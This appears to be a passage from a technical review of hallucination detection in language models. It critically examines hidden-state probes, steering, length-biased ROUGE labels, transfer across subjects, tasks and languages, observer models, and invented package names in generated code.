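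How detectors compare also depends on the questions. A model may repeat TruthfulQA's misconceptions with confidence, so methods that measure confidence do badly there. On three other datasets, Cho and colleagues found that P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 with Qwen2-7B, while a detector that compares a hidden state with the averages for correct and false answers reached 0.91 to 0.97. They therefore claim an advantage for the hidden-state detector only on misconceptions. Semantic entropy is also at a disadvantage in the paired set-up because it ignores the supplied answer.

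The small gain on identifiers also needs careful interpretation. Li and colleagues counted a response as wrong only if it contained an identifier that does not exist, so giving a real identifier for the wrong weakness did not count as wrong. The same identifiers could appear in the training and test data, and a baseline that used only the identifier reached an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. The baseline may have memorised many of the invented identifiers, which would leave little room for improvement.

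Measuring the gain as a share of the baseline's errors removes most of this ceiling effect. For Llama's identifiers, the baseline put 2.9% of pairs in the wrong order, and hidden states reduced this by about a seventh. For its multiple-choice answers, the baseline put 23.1% in the wrong order, and hidden states reduced this by about a sixth. The proportions are almost the same for Qwen. By this measure, hidden states were about equally useful on both tasks.

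The hidden states added information, since all four confidence intervals in the main comparison were above zero, but that information may not be about truth. The baseline represented text by counting words and short strings of characters, which capture little of a question's meaning. Hidden states represent meaning much better and could have helped just by indicating which questions were difficult. A baseline with a strong text encoder would test this explanation.

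### What steering proves

Detection only shows that a direction in the hidden states correlates with correct answers. Steering tests whether moving along that direction changes what the model writes. If $w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, Cho and colleagues replaced each hidden state $h$ at one layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

Qwen2-7B's error rate on 617 held-out TruthfulQA questions fell from 56% to 52% with $\alpha = 5$ and rose to 61% with $\alpha = -5$. Across the same range, a random direction changed the rate by 0.8 points, and a direction at right angles to $w$ by 0.3. The probe's direction changed error rates by 2.8 to 10 points on all six models tested.

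The comparison with other directions is good evidence that the effect did not come from disturbing the model in general. The probe's direction influences the model's answers, but it could represent a tendency to doubt popular beliefs rather than truth. More doubt would reduce errors on TruthfulQA whether or not the model could recognise truth. Steering the model on questions where the popular belief is correct would separate the two explanations, because a direction for doubt should increase errors there and a direction for truth should not. Cho and colleagues tested steering only on the dataset they used to train the probe.

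They also erased the direction, and detection fell to about chance in all five models tested. Any feature that separates the two groups would pass this test, as it would pass Lee and colleagues' test of removing the mean shift.

### Labels that punish long answers

A detector's score also depends on the labels used to grade it. Many experiments label answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference answer in the same order. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of the answer and by the length of the reference, then combines the two fractions into an F1 score. Experiments commonly count an answer as a hallucination if its F1 score is below 0.3.

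If the reference is one word and an answer of $n$ words contains it once, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

If the reference answer is "Columbia", the answer "Columbia" scores 1. "The capital of South Carolina is Columbia" has seven words and scores 0.25, so the rule labels it a hallucination. With a one-word reference, the rule mislabels any correct answer of six or more words. A detector that measures only length would then look good, because the labels depend on length.

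*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures how labelling answers with ROUGE affects the results of six detectors that need no training on labels. It first compares ROUGE with human judgments of 200 answers from Mistral-7B. People judged only 40% of the answers that ROUGE flagged to be wrong, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o-mini flagged. ROUGE would probably do better on ordinary answers, because the sample deliberately included cases where the two methods disagreed.

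Changing the labels from ROUGE to the judge lowered many detectors' scores. On NQ-Open with Mistral-7B, EigenScore's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.67, perplexity's from 0.85 to 0.58 and semantic entropy's from 0.84 to 0.73. The paper gives perplexity's drop as 45.9%, but that is the loss as a share of the new score, and as a share of the original score it is 31%. Semantic entropy was more stable overall, and its average on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.75 to 0.76.

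Length remained a useful predictor even with the judge's labels. When the models received five example questions in the prompt, the average AUROCs were:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length across ten answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, so it may add little information beyond a word count in this setting. Semantic entropy's correlations with length were lower, at 0.44 and 0.63.

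False answers in these datasets tended to be longer, so the link between length and falsehood isn't just a fault in the labels. Length is still a poor substitute for truth, since a developer could make it uninformative by telling the model to answer in one word. *The Illusion of Progress* did not test trained probes, but a probe trained on ROUGE labels would probably learn to detect length. Using a language model to judge the answers only partly solves the problem, because Valjakka and colleagues found that the result then depends on the judge's instructions.

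### Clues in paired answers

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question rules out the question's difficulty and familiarity as explanations for a detector's results. But someone has to write or select the wrong answer, which can introduce differences in wording.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested prompts that contain both a correct and a false answer. To find out how much the wording reveals, they built a control that compares the words of the answers and uses no hidden states. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Their formula compares the two answers and yields one number per pair, so it does not fully explain how the control ranks individual answers.

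Their experiment with DRIFT provides more direct evidence. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval's prepared answers but only 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself. SAPLMA scored 0.54 on the prepared answers, so not every probe benefits from the clues in those answers.

Supporters of probes can reasonably answer this criticism with results from HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat as a test of freely written answers. DRIFT and SAPLMA both scored 0.91 on it with Llama-3.3-70B. The text control scored 0.77 in the main results, although the paper elsewhere gives a figure of about 0.50 for this kind of data. On either figure, both probes used information that the control could not.

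Cho and colleagues also tried to rule out length and wording as explanations for the probe's performance. Each prompt contained only one answer, and a probe that used only length scored 0.54. Balancing the lengths of correct and false answers reduced the main probe's performance by 1.3%. They then wrote five paraphrases of each answer and tested the probe on questions left out of its training. It scored 0.93, so it had not just memorised particular phrases.

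Paraphrasing still leaves some clues to whether an answer is true. Many true answers in TruthfulQA deny a superstition or a popular claim, and a paraphrase keeps the denial. The probe for GPT-2 may rely on such patterns, since it reached 0.80 even though this 124-million-parameter model probably encodes few of the facts involved. Testing a text classifier trained on the same pairs would show how much of that score depends on facts the model encodes.

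Supporters of probes have their best evidence in an experiment by Orgad and colleagues, which avoids many of these problems by using a probe to choose among 30 answers to the same question. The model wrote all the answers itself, so no false ones were planted. Because the answers shared a question, the probe could not rely on the question's difficulty or a familiar subject. Its choices helped most on questions where the model was usually wrong or inconsistent. Choosing the most common answer fails when most answers are wrong in the same way, so the probe must have used something other than how often an answer appeared. Repeating the experiment with answers of equal length would show whether length contributed to the gain.

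## Do detectors work on new subjects, languages and models?

Most trained detectors usually perform worse when the subject, kind of task or language differs from their training data. A detector that measured truth itself would work as well on medicine as on film trivia, and as well in Arabic as in English. A probe trained on one model's hidden states can't be used on another model's, because the same entry in the hidden-state vector represents something different in each.

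### New subjects

In *When Answers Stray from Questions*, Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) tested SAPLMA, the standard single-layer probe, on biomedical questions from BioASQ. Across four models, its AUROC was 0.76 to 0.83 when trained on other BioASQ questions, but only 0.55 to 0.64 when trained on general questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions.

An early attempt to reduce this loss changed the model's input. A hidden state helps to predict the next token, so it contains a lot of information about the subject that has nothing to do with truth. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRISM, which places each statement inside a question: "Does the statement '[statement]' accurately reflect the truth?" The probe uses the hidden state at the end of this question, just before the model would answer.

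Zhang and colleagues tested what such prompts change, using SAPLMA's six topics of true and false sentences. For each topic, they computed the direction from the average internal state for false statements to the average for true ones. PRISM's prompt raised the share of variation along this direction from 7% to 15%. A similar prompt made the directions more alike across topics, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.46 to 0.79. For cities and inventions, the similarity rose from 0.25 to 0.85, so a probe trained on cities should work much better on inventions with the prompt than without it.

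When SAPLMA was trained on one topic and tested on the others, PRISM raised its accuracy from 66% to 77% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 69% to 80% on the 13B version. These scores come only from new topics, so they don't show how much accuracy is still lost by changing topic. The researchers also chose PRISM's prompt using labelled sentences from all six topics, including the test topics. This probably made little difference, because all ten prompts they tried improved a simpler classifier. On the 7B model's answers to TruthfulQA questions, PRISM raised SAPLMA's AUROC by only 3 to 6 points when training and testing used mostly different question categories.

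Yao and colleagues leave the prompt alone and remove part of the answer's hidden state instead. Their method, Question-Answer Orthogonal Decomposition (QAOD), takes the hidden state of the question's last token, $h_Q$, and that of the answer's last token, $h_A$, at the same layer. It then subtracts the part of the answer vector that lies along the question vector:

$$v_\perp = h_A - \frac{h_A \cdot h_Q}{\lVert h_Q \rVert^2}\, h_Q$$

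Suppose the question vector is (4, 3) and the answer vector is (5, 10). Their dot product is 50 and the question vector's squared length is 25, so the method subtracts 2 × (4, 3) = (8, 6) and leaves (−3, 4). An answer vector of (9, 13) also leaves (−3, 4), because it differs from the first only along the question's direction. If a change of subject mostly moves answers along that direction, the subtraction cancels much of the change. In the two Qwen3 models, the part along the question's direction moved most between general and biomedical questions, and the remainder moved least.

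QAOD then selects the layers and vector entries that best separate correct from false answers and trains a small neural network on them. One version uses only the remainder, and another adds the question's hidden state. The table gives AUROC on BioASQ. The score to the left of each arrow is from training on BioASQ, and the score to the right is from training on general questions.

| Model | SAPLMA | QAOD, remainder only | QAOD, question added |
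|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.76 → 0.59 | 0.75 → 0.72 | 0.81 → 0.71 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.79 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.76 | 0.83 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.82 → 0.55 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.72 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.83 → 0.64 | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.86 → 0.74 |

With the remainder alone, the probe's score fell by only about 2 points. Adding the question gave the best scores on familiar material but made the probe more dependent on the subject.

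The subtraction explains only part of QAOD's lead over SAPLMA on the new subject. On the two Qwen3 models, Yao and colleagues also tested a probe that used the whole answer vector but kept QAOD's selection of layers and entries. It scored 0.66 and 0.72, so other parts of the design account for about half of the lead on the smaller model and more than half on the larger. Placing the question and answer vectors side by side, without subtraction, gave 0.70 and 0.76. On the larger model, subtraction improved on this by little more than 0.01, which is too small a gain to trust from a single training run.

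A probe that used only the question scored 0.71 and 0.73, so much of a detector's performance on a new subject may come from estimating how hard the question is rather than from detecting a false answer.

### New kinds of task

A change of task can hurt a detector's performance just as much. Wang, Liu and colleagues' classifier for news summaries did little better than guessing on HaluEval, and Orgad and colleagues' probes transferred mainly between similar tasks.

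Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) provide a more detailed comparison in *Grounding Probes*. They trained probes on RAGTruth to judge whether a supplied document supports a response, then applied them to HaluEval. The ranges below cover probes on four models.

| Task | RAGTruth (familiar) | HaluEval (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.86–0.87 | 0.84–0.94 |
| Summarisation | 0.77–0.84 | 0.64–0.70 |
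| Dialogue | not included | 0.68–0.80 |

The probes lost 10 to 17 points on summarisation even though both datasets include it, so sharing a task does not guarantee transfer. The good results on question answering warrant some caution, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that HaluEval's false answers were easy to identify from their wording.

How well a detector works also depends on the kind of error. *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that hidden-state probes catch factual errors but miss faulty logic, while checks of written reasoning do the reverse.

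Two invented answers show how this could happen. In one, a model reasons that all trains from Leeds stop at York, that this train stops at York, and that it must therefore come from Leeds. The conclusion doesn't follow, but a probe that detects false facts may miss the error because both premises may be true. In the other, the model reasons that embassies are in a country's capital, that the capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah, and that the embassy must therefore be in Jeddah. The capital is actually Riyadh, but a check of the logic would accept the answer because the conclusion follows from the premises.

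PRISM had a related weakness with pairs of statements joined by "or". When Zhang and colleagues trained SAPLMA on plain statements, PRISM's prompt raised its accuracy on negated statements from 49% to 73% with the 7B model, but accuracy on the "or" statements rose only from 50% to 53%. An "or" statement is true if either half is true, so recognising that one half is false is not enough to judge the whole.

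Orgad and colleagues' probes did well on maths after training on maths answers, so hidden states can carry signs of a wrong solution as well as of a factual error. A developer who wants to detect faulty reasoning should include examples of it in the probe's training data rather than expect a probe trained on trivia to find it.

### New languages

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tested transfer between English and Arabic in *CrossHallu*. Six models answered 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and in Arabic translation, and GPT-4o labelled the answers. The detector used the same kinds of measurement as HalluShift. The table shows the AUROC after training in the test language to the left of each arrow, and after training in the other language to the right.

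| Model | Arabic answers | English answers |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.65 → 0.51 | 0.70 → 0.57 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.79 → 0.43 | 0.70 → 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.67 → 0.66 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.72 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 → 0.67 | 0.70 → 0.60 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.83 → 0.57 |

The average loss was 12 points on Arabic answers and 13 on English ones, but the models differed widely. The detector for Phi-4-mini lost almost nothing, although Alansari and colleagues write that there was a loss for every model. The detector for SILMA fell below chance in both directions. They suggest that multilingual models represent the two languages more similarly than models built mainly for Arabic, such as ALLaM and SILMA. Aya's results fit this explanation on Arabic answers, but its detector lost 26 points on English ones.

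These results also depend on having a batch of answers in the new language, which a developer may not have at the start. Features have different ranges in English and Arabic, so the researchers rescaled them separately for each language. This rescaling needs the batch of answers but no labels.

Training on a different Arabic dataset often did not hurt the detectors' performance. On HalluScore, a set of questions written for Arabic, detectors trained on the Arabic TruthfulQA beat those trained on HalluScore for four of the six models. Alansari and colleagues think HalluScore is a poor training set because its questions are more ambiguous. The models also answered most of its questions wrongly, which left few correct answers to train on. Changing both the language and the dataset lowered performance. Detectors trained on HalluScore had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.65 on English TruthfulQA, compared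 with 0.67 to 0.83 for those trained on the English answers.

Detection also gets harder in languages that a model has seen less often. Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) show this in *MultiHaluDet*, which describes a detector that combines measurements from many layers. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate two English datasets. With Mistral-7B, the detector's AUROCs were:

| Language | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
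|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Bangla | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Amharic | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The paper presents these results as transfer between languages, but doesn't make clear whether the detector was trained only on English or on each language separately. If it was trained on each language, the decline reflects weaker hidden states in Bangla and Amharic, not a loss from moving the detector to a new language.

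The high absolute scores are also a poor guide to how well the detector would work in practice, because the model read existing answers instead of generating its own. In the TriviaQA set, the correct answers came from the dataset and the false ones from Gemma-2-2B, so the detector could have learned to recognise Gemma's style.

### A second model as the reader

Developers can use internal-state methods on text from closed models, whose operators don't share hidden states, by running the finished text through an open model, called an observer model. The observer processes the text without generating any of its own, and the developer trains a probe on its hidden states. The same probe can then score text from any source.

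*A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) used an observer model before Rathmayr and colleagues did, though they write that they know of no earlier probe of this kind. Their observer receives the source documents, the question and the response. Their Grounding Probe averages the hidden states of the response's tokens at a middle layer, compresses the average to 512 numbers and applies a logistic regression. They trained it on 15,090 RAGTruth responses with human labels.

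With observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the probe reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89 on 2,700 test responses. Asking the same observers whether a response contained unsupported claims gave AUROCs of only 0.42 to 0.73. This comparison used a single untuned prompt, so better prompts might narrow the gap.

The overall score makes the task look easier than it is for any one model's output. The responses came from six models, whose rates of unsupported responses ranged from 9% to 56%. A probe can raise its overall score by recognising text from an unreliable model, even if it can't tell that model's supported responses from its unsupported ones. When Rathmayr and colleagues scored each model separately, AUROC with the 14B observer averaged 0.86. It was 0.81 for GPT-4 and 0.82 for GPT-3.5, the two closed models.

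To test the probe on an unfamiliar model, they left each model's responses out of the training data in turn. In the strictest version, which also kept the test documents out of training, AUROC changed by an average of −0.003, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.013. The true loss could therefore be nearly 2 points, but even that would be small compared with most of the losses from a new subject, task or language. All six models date from 2023, however, and a current model may make different errors.

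The alarm threshold may transfer less well than the ranking. F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.76 overall at the default threshold but only 0.40 on each of the two closed models, where unsupported responses were rare. A developer would need to choose a new threshold for each model being checked.

Since an observer receives only text, a developer could also train an ordinary text classifier. LettuceDetect, a much smaller model that marks unsupported passages, reached an AUROC of 0.86 on the same responses and had a higher F1 than the probe. Averaging the scores from LettuceDetect and the probe raised AUROC to 0.92, so the observer's hidden states added information that the text classifier missed.

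### What an observer can and cannot detect

A model's hidden states depend only on its weights and the text it has processed, so running the writer again on the same prompt and answer would reproduce the hidden states it had while writing. An observer is therefore not at a disadvantage because it processes the text afterwards. However, it has different weights from the writer, and so has learned different things. It may also lack part of the prompt, such as a company's hidden instructions.

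In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tested whether a writer's own hidden states are more useful than an observer's. The task was to find the first token of each unsupported passage in Mistral-7B's answers to RAGTruth questions. They trained the same five classifiers on Mistral's hidden states and on those of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter observer. The table gives PR-AUC scores; guessing would score 0.005.

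| Classifier | Mistral's own states | SmolLM2 as observer |
|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with label rules | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| Recurrent network with attention and label rules | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with label rules | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The label rules come from a component that learns which sequences of labels are possible. For example, an unsupported passage can't continue before it has started. The observer did better than the writer's own hidden states with all three classifiers that used these rules, and worse with the two simpler ones. The test contained only 57 passages and the researchers trained each classifier once, so the small differences could be due to chance. Gupta and Buscaldi present the result as preliminary. It suggests that a small observer can compete with the writer's hidden states, but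 not that observers are generally better.

Both of these experiments on RAGTruth test whether a given document supports the response. An observer is least disadvantaged on this task, because the document and the response contain what it needs to judge this, regardless of what the writer had learned.

World facts are harder to check. If a closed model names the birthplace of a little-known chemist, an observer that has learned nothing about the chemist has no good basis for telling whether the answer is true or invented. It also has no access to signs of the closed model's uncertainty, such as almost equal probabilities for several towns. If both models learned the same misconception, the observer may treat the error as correct, but if only the closed model learned it, the observer could detect an error that the closed model's own hidden states don't indicate.

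There is some evidence that observers can help with world facts. Researchers reported in 2025 that simple probes could judge the factual accuracy of long answers, in tests on open models with up to 405 billion parameters. The probes also worked on text from other models when smaller open models served as observers, supplying the hidden states. Researchers could test how far this extends by using observers on answers from current closed models, and by separately scoring facts the observer has and has not learned.

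## What counts as a hallucination in code?

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for several kinds of error in generated code. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, studied only recommendations of software packages that do not exist. Tian, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *CodeHalu*, include any code that looks plausible but fails to run as expected or to meet the specification. Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTD*, also include syntax errors, so they count every incorrect program as a hallucination. This addition makes little difference, because models rarely make syntax errors. Tian and colleagues found them at an average rate of 0.002 across 16 models.

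A detector of "code hallucinations" may therefore be looking for invented names or for ordinary bugs, which are very different tasks.

### Four errors

These Python examples show the range:

```python
import invented_package         # no registry has this package

datetime.timedelta(year=1)      # real function, invented parameter

datetime.datetime.now()         # the task asked for the time in zone tz

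def largest_products(a, b, n):  # runs, but returns the wrong numbers
    return [a[i] * b[i] for i in range(n)]
```

A package is a bundle of ready-made code that developers download by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails.

*LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the invented parameter in output from CodeGen, a code-writing model. Python's `timedelta` accepts days and weeks but not years, so the correct solution converted a year to 365 days. The line that ignores the time zone simplifies a mistake made by another model, PanGu-α.

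*Efficient Hallucination Detection in Automatic Code Generation* (Andriushchenko, Garaev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an incorrect function written by DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B. The function should multiply every number in one list by every number in the other and return the `n` largest results, but it multiplies only numbers in the same position. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 with `n` = 2, it returns 4 and 10 instead of 18 and 15.

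The invented package and the invented parameter resemble false facts. Each implies a claim about the world that anyone can check without knowing what the program is for. Ignoring the time zone is more like a summary that departs from its source, since the code is wrong only relative to the instructions. The product function looks like a reasoning error, because everything it refers to exists but the method does not solve the problem. The model may instead have misread the task, and it is impossible to tell which from the code alone.

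The distinction matters for detection because probes on hidden states seem to catch factual errors better than faulty logic, at least in prose.

### Two taxonomies

Tian and colleagues classify errors by what goes wrong when the program runs, while Zhang and colleagues classify them by what the code conflicts with: the task, public knowledge or the surrounding project. Their definitions would sort the four examples, and three others, roughly as follows:

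| Error | Tian and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Invented package | Naming | Project context |
| Invented parameter | Mapping (wrong data types, values or structures) | Factual knowledge |
| Ignored time zone | Logic | Task requirement |
| Wrong products | Logic | Task requirement |
| Call to a function missing from the project | Naming | Project context |
| Too much memory used | Resource | Task requirement |
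| Working but unsafe code | None | Task requirement |

Both schemes put the ignored time zone and the wrong products in the same category, so neither separates a misread task from faulty reasoning. The schemes differ on security. Zhang and colleagues include an example in which a model reads a settings file with `yaml.load` instead of the safer `yaml.safe_load`, even though the code can return the right data. Tian and colleagues deliberately leave such risks out.

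Project errors are hard to classify as errors of either fact or reasoning. PanGu-α called a function `generate_default_schema()` in a project where the real name was `generate_default_observer_schema_dict()`. Zhang and colleagues note that this is also a factual error, but about facts that are usually private. A model cannot have learned a private name in training. If the prompt includes the name, the model has failed to follow its source. Otherwise, it can only guess.

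How often each type of error occurs depends heavily on the tasks. Zhang and colleagues had six models write code for 230 tasks from real Python projects and sorted the errors by hand. Conflicts with the task made up 43.5% of the errors, conflicts with public knowledge 31.9%, and conflicts with the project 24.6%. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) found that errors about libraries and projects came largely from tasks based on real projects rather than from self-contained functions. Using standard coding benchmarks, Voronkova and colleagues attribute about 78% of incorrect programs to logical errors.

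Tian and colleagues report even higher rates of faulty logic, from 78% to 100% across 17 models. Ten of those models had a rate of zero for errors in importing modules. The benchmark tests each kind of error on problems where models had already made it often, so these rates don't measure what share of models' ordinary mistakes each kind makes up.

### Checking code against the outside world

Researchers label invented packages by extracting the names from generated code and looking them up in the registry. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) distinguishes fictitious names that the model invents from those already in the user's prompt. *PackMonitor* (2026) also counts a package from the wrong ecosystem, such as a JavaScript package in a Python program, as a hallucination.

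Looking up package names takes little time. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, made 14,821 requests to check names, in two rounds of less than 90 minutes each. But a package can exist and still be useless for the task, or dangerous. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone registers a name that models tend to invent and uploads malicious code under it. A lookup then finds the package and doesn't flag the name. Churilov therefore compared each package's creation date with when the model wrote the name. About 1% of the invented names were registered as packages within six months.

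Researchers usually label whole programs by running tests that compare the program's output with the expected output, so the quality of the label depends on the tests. A test that gives `largest_products` only lists of one number each would miss its error, because the function returns the correct result for such lists. Tests of output also miss some ignored requirements. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes a bubble sort when asked for a merge sort, which produces the same sorted list. Voronkova and colleagues add that tests may be unavailable, expensive or unsafe to run, and that they are hard to write for user interfaces and distributed systems.

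Even so, package registries and tests make code easy to check externally in a way that most prose is not. No registry lists everyone's birthplace, for example. A detector that only estimates from hidden states whether a public package exists therefore adds little to a registry lookup, unless it can intervene before the model writes the name. Detectors are more useful for programs without adequate tests.

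### Finding the wrong line

A failed test shows that a program is wrong but not where the error is. Collu-Bench, a 2024 dataset of generated code by Jiang and colleagues, marks the first error and labels everything after it as hallucinated. This labels too much, because if the first error in a function is in line 3, a harmless `return` statement in line 5 also counts as hallucinated.

Andriushchenko and colleagues relabelled Collu-Bench's programs by comparing each one line by line with a correct solution. Lines that appear only in the generated program count as hallucinated. If the generated program only omits something, they label the first line after the gap as hallucinated, even if that line is correct.

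The comparison looks at text, not at what the code does, so it penalises a correct program written differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues give this example:

```python
# Generated program
def cube_Sum(n):
    sum = 0
    for i in range(1, n+1):
        sum += (2 * i) ** 3
    return sum

# Correct solution
def cube_Sum(n):
    num = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        num += (2 * i) ** 3
    return num
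```

Both functions add up the cubes of the first `n` even numbers, and both return 72 for `n` = 2. But the total is named `sum` in one and `num` in the other, so the lines that set and return it are labeled as hallucinated. The loop line gets the same label because the spacing around a plus sign differs.

To measure how noisy the labels from the line-by-line comparison are, Andriushchenko and colleagues labelled 205 programs by hand. The comparison reached an F1 of 0.73 against the hand labels, while random labels scored 0.51. Labels from GPT-5.2 reached 0.95, which contradicts the paper's statement that the comparison is more effective than using a language model as judge. Retraining the main detectors on GPT-5.2's labels did not change their ranking, so the noise probably affects the detectors' absolute scores more than their relative performance.

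### How often do models invent packages?

Most later work cites the figures on invented packages from Spracklen and colleagues, who generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript with 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In total, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

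Many of these invented packages recurred when the same prompt was run again. IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) reports that when researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced invented packages, ten times each, 43% of the invented packages came back every time. This repetition makes a name more useful to an attacker and limits detectors that look for variation between samples.

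These figures are now out of date. Churilov ran the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and package hallucination rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, had a rate of 4.8%, which no longer stood out. The best rate hardly improved, since GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the 2024 study, had already reached 3.6%.

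Small open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. Their overall package hallucination rates ranged from 16% for Mistral-7B to 48% for Qwen-1.5B. These rates are not directly comparable with Churilov's because the models had to list useful packages rather than write programs.

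### When a real module counts as invented

A simple PyPI lookup treats Python's standard library modules, such as `os`, `math` and `json`, as invented, because they come with the language and are not on PyPI. If a model recommends `requests`, which is on PyPI, together with `os` and an invented package, the true hallucination rate is one in three, but the lookup gives two in three.

Djire and colleagues measured the effect by scoring the same Python recommendations with and without a list of standard modules. With ordinary sampling, the average hallucination rate was 24.7% with the list and 32.3% without it. The gap was largest for self-refinement, in which a model criticises and revises its own output. Its rate was 19.0% with the list and 28.4% without it, a difference of 9.4 points. In Ruby the gap never exceeded 2.5 points. The error can also change which method looks better. Greedy decoding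 beat self-refinement by one point without the list, but the two were almost level with it.

Djire and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated Python hallucination rates by up to 9.4 points. Their experiment does not establish this, because it used output from their own models, not data from the earlier studies. Churilov, who extracted names using Spracklen and colleagues' approach, found no standard modules among the supposed hallucinations. Subtracting 9.4 points from the 2024 figures would therefore be wrong.

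Churilov found two other errors in earlier versions of the same study. The lists of package names were out of date and lacked newer packages. The second error involved packages that are installed under one name and imported under another, such as PyYAML, which a program imports as `yaml`. Correcting the labels lowered every model's hallucination rate by about a fifth. The list of names that all five models invented shrank from 127 to 104, and 26 of the earlier entries were correct import statements.

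### Three senses of "transfer to code"

A claim that a method developed on prose transfers to code can mean any of the following:

- A decoding method helps on code. DoLa, for example, would have to lower the package hallucination rate compared with ordinary decoding, without making the recommendations less useful.
- A detector's design works after retraining on code. The researchers keep the kind of input and classifier, but train it on programs with labelled errors.
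- A detector trained on prose works on code unchanged. A probe trained on TriviaQA answers, for example, would have to give wrong programs higher risk scores than correct ones.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. If a detector works after being retrained on code, the model's internal states contain information about errors in code, but the detector may use different information from a probe for prose. Applying a prose detector to code unchanged is the most demanding test, because probes often transfer poorly even between sets of prose questions. Djire and colleagues tested decoding methods, while Andriushchenko and colleagues and Voronkova and colleagues trained their detectors on code.

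## Does contrasting layers reduce invented package names?

Contrasting layers makes some models invent fewer package names and others more. In a 2026 test on eight small models, DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts layers, did worse on average than greedy decoding, which needs no access to a model's layers.

DoLa's premise is that facts a model recalls from its training data gain probability in the late layers, so it should help with package names such as that of a YAML parser. It may help less when a developer asks for something that no package does, because there is no correct name to recall. Many package names also combine familiar words, so a model can build a convincing false one from real parts. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model using DoLa was asked to suggest packages for distributed GPU training. It first named `tensorflow-gpu`, which exists, and then `nccl-cuda`,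 which doesn't, although NCCL and CUDA are both real Nvidia software.

### ActLCD on nine models

The example comes from their test of ActLCD, which uses a trained network to decide when to apply DoLa's contrast. They ran nine models, including four specialised in code, on Spracklen and colleagues' package benchmark and looked up every recommended name. The table shows package hallucination rates in per cent, with Python before each slash and JavaScript after it.

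| Model | Greedy | DoLa | SLED | ActLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.0 / 11.1 | 16.8 / 17.4 | 19.0 / 11.2 | 16.2 / 8.6 |
| GLM-4 9B | 18.6 / 9.6 | 18.9 / 14.5 | 19.1 / 10.6 | 14.9 / 13.1 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 19.0 / 11.0 | 15.9 / 12.7 | 19.1 / 11.0 | 13.4 / 10.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.0 / 14.4 | 16.4 / 8.1 | 16.4 / 12.9 | 13.6 / 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.5 / 17.4 | 16.2 / 12.4 | 17.4 / 16.5 | 14.0 / 8.2 |
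| CodeGemma 7B | 14.6 / 12.9 | 14.6 / 22.4 | 14.6 / 13.4 | 11.2 / 11.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 11.9 / 14.2 | 11.1 / 9.9 | 11.7 / 14.1 | 10.5 / 8.9 |
| Codestral 22B | 8.7 / 9.1 | 9.8 / 8.8 | 8.7 / 9.1 | 7.7 / 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 13.2 / 10.8 | 13.4 / 11.8 | 12.1 / 11.3 | 11.9 / 5.9 |
| Average | 15.9 / 12.3 | 14.8 / 13.1 | 15.3 / 12.2 | 12.6 / 8.4 |

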